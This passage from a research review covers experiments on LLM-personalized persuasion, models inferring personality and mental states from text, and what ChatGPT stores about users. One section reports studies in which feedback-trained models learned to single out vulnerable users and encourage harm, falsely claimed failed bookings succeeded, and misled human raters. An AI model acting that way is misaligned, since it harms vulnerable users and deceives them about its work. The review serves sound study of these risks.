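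The case established that a company had misused personal data, but neither investigation measured whether its psychological profiles affected votes. Estimating that effect would have required comparing targeted voters with similar voters who received untargeted messages.

### Political messages written for the individual

Researchers have since made that comparison in survey experiments. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues pretested a set of messages, then used machine learning and survey data on demographics and politics to choose the most effective ones for each group. Targeting had a significant advantage over untargeted strategies, but only on some issues. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, describe the study as the most extensive evaluation up to that time.

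Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether a language model could write the messages. They collected similar details by questionnaire and gave them to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, which wrote some participants a message tailored to their details on one of four issues. Others got a message tailored to the wrong details, a generic message or no persuasive message. Compared with no persuasive message, the generic messages moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The effect of the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from that of either other kind. Tailoring to nine details worked no better than tailoring to one.

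Their results on support for NATO show how a comparison with mismatched messages can mislead. The generic message moved opinions by 8.4 points, correctly tailored messages by 5.6, and wrongly tailored ones by only 1.0. A study with just the two tailored groups would have counted as a success for targeting.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and personal details from a survey to tailor political messages. They ran two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Every kind of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. However, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they may have missed a smaller advantage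 from tailoring.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated political ads as slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their scores on a personality questionnaire. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, political ads targeted by personality kept their small advantage over untargeted ones even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. If that holds more widely, telling people about targeting may not make it less effective.

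### Debates and conversations with language models

Those messages were mostly one-way. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in 600 short debates, either with each other or with GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation from a survey. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing someone closer to its side than a human opponent without them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time.

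That figure compares GPT-4 with the details to humans without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of the model. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect. The personalized version did better, with odds about 49% higher, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). Human debaters did no better with the same information. Each of these four groups had 150 debates, so all the estimates are imprecise.

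Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect far more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models received the participant's initial attitude and their explanation of it. Other versions also used nine demographic and political details in training or to select responses. Participants had supplied all of this information themselves.

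Personalization added an average of 0.43 points over the same approach without it, and no version added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, so this is a gain of about 5%. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

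Poor inference is unlikely to explain the small gain, because people had told the researchers what they thought and why. That is far more relevant to a political argument than an estimate of their openness from Facebook Likes. If information this accurate and relevant adds only about half a point, a noisy guess at a personality trait should usually add less.

But the experiments measured only the value of information given to the model in advance. In a conversation, a model can also respond to objections and worries as they come up. The same study found that talking with a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. Some of that extra effect may come from adapting to the person's replies, and some from having room for more facts.

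The strongest results of 2026 suggest that AI persuades through facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The experiments did not test personalization, and they measured changes in attitudes relative to a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

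The advantage extended to donations as well as opinions. AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. A chatbot can therefore strongly influence someone without having a psychological profile of them.

### Advertisements and donations

The evidence for tailoring looks better in marketing. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles had more influence than untailored messages. The profiles came from questionnaires. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and concluded that personalized ads generally improve attitudes and intentions to buy compared with generic ones. However, personalization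 in advertising covers much more than psychological traits, and people who intend to buy something may not do so.

Personalization produces small and inconsistent gains when people have their own money at stake. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants ten cents each to keep or divide among six cancer charities. GPT-4.5 or human writers wrote the charities' posts. Participants reported their age, gender, politics and religiosity in a questionnaire, and each saw personalized, generic and wrongly personalized posts.

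In the first experiment (658 people), personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second (642 people), personalized posts raised 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalized ones. The 2.6-point difference between personalized and generic posts amounts to about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused the model's posts but had new human-written ones, and people had written the personalized ones for readers like themselves. That might explain part of the change, although the data do not show that personalization helped human writers more than the model.

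El Fraihi and colleagues ran messages written by language models as live ad campaigns on Meta's platforms. Three models tailored ads to four demographic groups by adjusting the tone, introducing themes relevant to the group or emphasizing different parts of the source material. The researchers used known demographic categories and did not infer anyone's psychology. The tailored ads did not significantly improve engagement compared with non-personalized ads, and some reduced it. Ads that people found appealing in a survey did not always perform better online. The study is strong evidence about how such ads perform in practice, but weaker evidence about how the wording affects any given reader, because the platform influenced who saw which ad.

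Data about users is still useful to advertisers. In *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), 1,810 Facebook users installed a browser extension that replaced some users' targeted ads with untargeted ones. Clicks fell sharply. Facebook's targeting relies heavily on inferences from behavior, but here it determined which products people saw, not whether the message was tailored to their personality. Someone looking for running shoes is more likely to click on an ad for shoes than on one for a mortgage, even if the mortgage ad is written to suit their personality.

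### Why the results differ

Sources disagree even about the overall pattern. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, an article about research by Teeny and Matz, says the common theme of the field is that individualized messages outperform generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, with some clear gains and other large studies finding little added value.

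Differences in sample size explain part of the variation in results. An experiment that can detect only differences of two points or more will usually miss a gain of 0.43 points, so the null result of Argyle and colleagues is compatible with the small positive effect in the much larger *Science* study. Small studies can also overestimate effects, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance in them.

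Results also depend on how researchers measure persuasion. People may rate a message as better suited to them without changing their behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect their donations. Simulated users are an even less reliable guide to how people will behave. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which simulations of users predicted that personalized chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behavior. Real participants who used the personalized chatbots showed no significant change compared with those who used a non-personalized version.

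This is a reason for caution about *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogues. Giving models an accurate profile of the client improved their scores, while an inaccurate one had little effect. *Ψ-Bench* concludes that models can use such information well and that their main difficulty is inferring the profile from the conversation. In the *Science* study, models had information directly from the participants and still gained little, which suggests a different limit.

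Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their null result. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have reduced each group to its most common view, and so written messages that people found stereotyped or off-putting. Errors about groups should matter less when a model has the person's own explanation of their opinion, as it did in the *Science* experiments. The small gain in those experiments therefore favors the first explanation, that people respond to political arguments in similar ways.

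Products may offer more opportunities to match messages to personality because the same product can appeal to people for different reasons. A puzzle, for example, can be exciting or relaxing. Even then, the match has to concern the product. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three experiments with 618 people and found that matching messages to personality had limited and inconsistent effects when the messages also differed in which features they described. Matching worked more reliably when every version described the same core features and only the style varied.

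Short messages may explain why the debates with GPT-4 showed a larger benefit. Salvi and colleagues told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by supplying many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. No experiment has yet tested this directly by giving the same model the same personal information and varying only how much it could write.

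## Language models that infer mental states from conversation, 2023 to 2026

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the model participants' answers to a questionnaire. A chatbot in everyday use can instead draw on the conversation, in which people often talk about their health, work and worries. Recent research has examined how much a language model can infer from such text, and how much of it a chatbot keeps.

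### Asking a model about a stranger

Researchers had to train the older programs on a normative group before the programs could estimate anything. A language model doesn't need a new group because it has already learned from huge amounts of text how different people write. A user can give it a stranger's posts and ask it to rate the writer's extraversion from 1 to 5. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model gets no labeled examples of the task. They still need people with known scores to check the ratings, but a user can skip that check and start immediately.

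Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, including age, location and income. In their example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

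The researchers labeled the Reddit profiles by reading them, without checking the answers with the users, and kept only the attributes they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when the text contained good clues. Commercial anonymization software reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location only from about 86% to 55%, because the software left in slang and local references.

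*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested whether language models can infer a psychological attribute, personality. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the latest 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 people in the myPersonality data and scored each person on the Big Five traits. The scores correlated with questionnaire results at 0.29 on average. This was no better than the 2013 predictions from Likes, and worse than the 0.37 average of a model trained specifically on Facebook posts. It was about as accurate as friends' ratings, which correlated with self-reports at 0.30 in a subgroup of 68 people.

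Language models had made personality inference much cheaper and easier, but not more accurate, and some of their errors differed between women and men. Women in the sample scored higher than men on neuroticism on the questionnaire, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference. The models rated women higher on all four other traits, although the questionnaire showed a difference in only one of these, agreeableness.

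### Accuracy since 2025

Later tests of zero-shot inference have done no better. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on transcripts of 555 interviews about people's recent experiences, and the highest correlation with any trait was 0.27. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used 518 of these interviews and also got weak, inconsistent results from prompting GPT-5 mini. Both studies used small or older models, so the best current ones may do better.

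Zhu and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, which means training it further on examples of the task. They used the transcripts and test scores of 80% of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness.

These figures are exceptionally high, but they come from only about 100 people. The interviews came from five projects that asked different questions of different groups, including firefighters, first-year students and patients with multiple sclerosis. A model can easily distinguish a firefighter from a student, so if the groups differed in average conscientiousness, it could score well without detecting any differences among firefighters. Fine-tuning also reintroduces the need for a normative group.

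Interviews also differ from requests to a chatbot. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and fine-tuned a smaller language model on them. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model was up to 60% accurate for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. How good that is depends on how many levels each trait was divided into, since guessing would be right 50% of the time with two equally common levels and 33% with three.

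Results for mental states are better. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated symptoms of mental disorders from a few minutes of recorded speech. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 on average with people's own reports and followed daily changes. Friends, relatives and clinicians do about as well, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.45. People keeping a diary are trying to describe how they feel, which makes the task easier than inferring anxiety from a request for help with a spreadsheet.

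*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested inference from chatbot conversations with simulated users. One language model played 240 people with profiles from a US health survey, and another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the conversation then tried to infer 21 attributes of each person. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and it recovered about a third of each profile. It was much less accurate about how often the person felt depressed (51%) or received emotional support (40%).

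The simulated users were also unusually open about their mental health. Their level of depression could be inferred from 86% of the conversations, compared with 27% of real counseling sessions. The study therefore probably overestimates how much a typical conversation reveals about mental health, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Inferring beliefs is a separate skill, which psychologists test with stories about characters who are mistaken or don't mean what they say. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults on stories involving sarcasm and white lies. The survey also describes an objection that such tests measure whether a model can predict a character's behavior, not whether it can adapt to the person it is talking to. It concludes that language models can assist with psychological assessment but cannot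 yet replace validated tests when the stakes are high.

### From stored facts to inferences

Users often tell a chatbot things directly, so it doesn't need to infer them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish disclosed facts from inferences with the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She has disclosed that she wants sick leave, and the chatbot can store that fact as a memory. A model might also infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health from the same request. Deleting the stored fact would not necessarily remove inferences already drawn from it.

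A general user model draws such conclusions continuously. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tracks everything a person does on a computer, using observations such as screenshots, emails and notifications. A language model turns these observations into propositions, which are plain sentences about the user, and gives each a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with a confidence of 1.0 that the user is invited to a wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit.

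The system then looks up related propositions and revises them as new observations arrive. Each proposition also has a score for how quickly it is likely to go out of date. For example, someone remains a doctoral student for years but may finish fixing a particular bug within hours. Some propositions concern mental states. While the researchers were writing their paper, the system gave a confidence of 0.5 to the proposition that one of them was struggling with the evaluation section.

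Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the emails of 18 people, who judged 76% of its propositions about them accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence. The confidence scores therefore helped show which propositions to trust. But many propositions can be easy to get right, such as what someone is working on, so these figures can't be compared with accuracy on a personality test. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect).

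### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the notes, or "memories", that ChatGPT had saved about real people. They recruited 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users. In the conversations studied, about 9% of messages led ChatGPT to save a memory.

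ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a detected user request. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed any phrased differently. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

Psychological content appeared in 52% of the memories. Of these, 73% recorded desires (including preferences and goals), 16% intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. A memory could belong to more than one category. Desires appeared in about 38% of all memories and emotions in about 7%. A list of someone's goals would be more useful for choosing ads than a record of a passing emotion.

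Users had disclosed most of this information themselves. GPT-4o compared the memories with everything the user had written and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One weakly supported memory said that a user liked Nirvana, when the user had only asked for similar bands. The 77% covers all memories, and the share may be lower for psychological ones.

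The study's abstract gives a higher figure, describing 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. But 84% is actually the average share of words in a memory that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. This is a weak test of grounding because common words will match in any long history.

GPT-4o also assigned the categories. In a sample the researchers checked, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time for psychological information, but only 74% of the time for legally defined personal data. This makes it less certain that about a third of participants had health information in their memories, as the study found. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such sensitive details unless asked. The study had few participants, nearly three-quarters of them male, and covered only saved memories. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations without saving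 a separate note, so a user's list of memories no longer shows everything that may shape a reply.

A larger audit suggests that paraphrasing what users say can distort it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of memories unprompted. In some memories, it recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. For example, if someone mentions a bad week and the chatbot stores a note that they have depression, the error can affect every later conversation.

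Users also keep disclosing personal information after their first few chats. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) searched 1.24 million ChatGPT messages for personal disclosures, including mentions of mood and personality. On average, 52% of a user's disclosures came in the first half of their history and 48% in the second.

### How people react to what a model infers

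Few users see what a model could infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that applies the general user model's method to a person's ChatGPT history and shows them the resulting inferences. Eighteen people used it and rated 215 inferences about themselves. On average, they rated their interest at 4.3 out of 5, their comfort with the inferences at 4.0, and how upset they were at 1.7.

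Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected. Participants rated 166 inferences (77%) as accurate, but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of them. One participant objected to an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity because of the political climate.

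Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside software used it to act on the person's behalf. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem. All 18 participants lived in the United States. Most used chatbots daily, so people who avoid chatbots might have reacted more strongly.

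These preferences matter because chatbots have started to carry advertising. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads personalized to the conversation. When it announced them in January 2026, OpenAI promised not to share conversations with advertisers. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads on its platforms. Both companies can match ads to users without telling advertisers what they have inferred. The survey did not cover this arrangement, in which the company that people trusted most uses what it infers to target ads for the advertisers they trusted less.

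### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A company could also train its chatbot on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used simulated users because exposing real people to the results would have been unethical. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others rewarded sound advice.

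When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still advising the rest appropriately. It identified the gameable users from clues in their messages and background descriptions, such as signs that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It learned to do this because distinguishing them earned more approval, though nobody had programmed it to look for vulnerable people. Burr and Cristianini had predicted much the same of programs that sort users in ways no psychologist has named.

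The persuasion experiments did not measure this use of inference. A model that could not tell users apart would have had to encourage everyone or no one, and encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of them. Inference let the model keep giving the harmful reply to the users who welcomed it, whether or not it made the reply more persuasive. It also hid the problem from standard tests for flattery and toxic language, on which the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training.

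Two remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behavior had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked travel. Without the filter, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, whereas with the filter it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

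The simulation made vulnerability easy to detect, and real users may give fewer clues and less consistent feedback. Some evidence for the broader risk of training on approval does come from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. But that update flattered users in general and did not single out vulnerable ones.

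### Detecting distress and limiting inference

A chatbot that detects distress could also protect a vulnerable user by suggesting a helpline, no longer encouraging a dangerous plan, or advising them to talk to someone they trust. The diary study suggests that models can follow changes in symptoms about as well as a friend can, at least when people describe their feelings openly. False alarms would still be common in a general population, as they were for the Instagram classifier. They would be a minor annoyance if the chatbot only suggested a helpline, but could do real harm if they led to a call to the police.

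Other tools give users control over what a system infers or keeps. ChatGPT lets people view and delete saved memories. Shaikh and colleagues designed their general user model to keep its data on the user's device, let the user edit its propositions, and filter out information the user would not expect it to record. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct wrong inferences, hide some accurate ones from third parties, and have others expire once a task was finished. But approving every inference would soon become tiresome, and people might click "accept" without reading.

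Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, to keep chatbots from forming sensitive memories about users. It warns users what a chatbot might store and suggests less personal wording. For example, someone who writes that they need to quit cannabis could instead ask for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged that the reworded versions almost always revealed less and that about nine in ten still got a useful answer. But people who ask how to quit cannabis are more likely than average to use it, so a model can still infer from the reworded question that the user may use cannabis.
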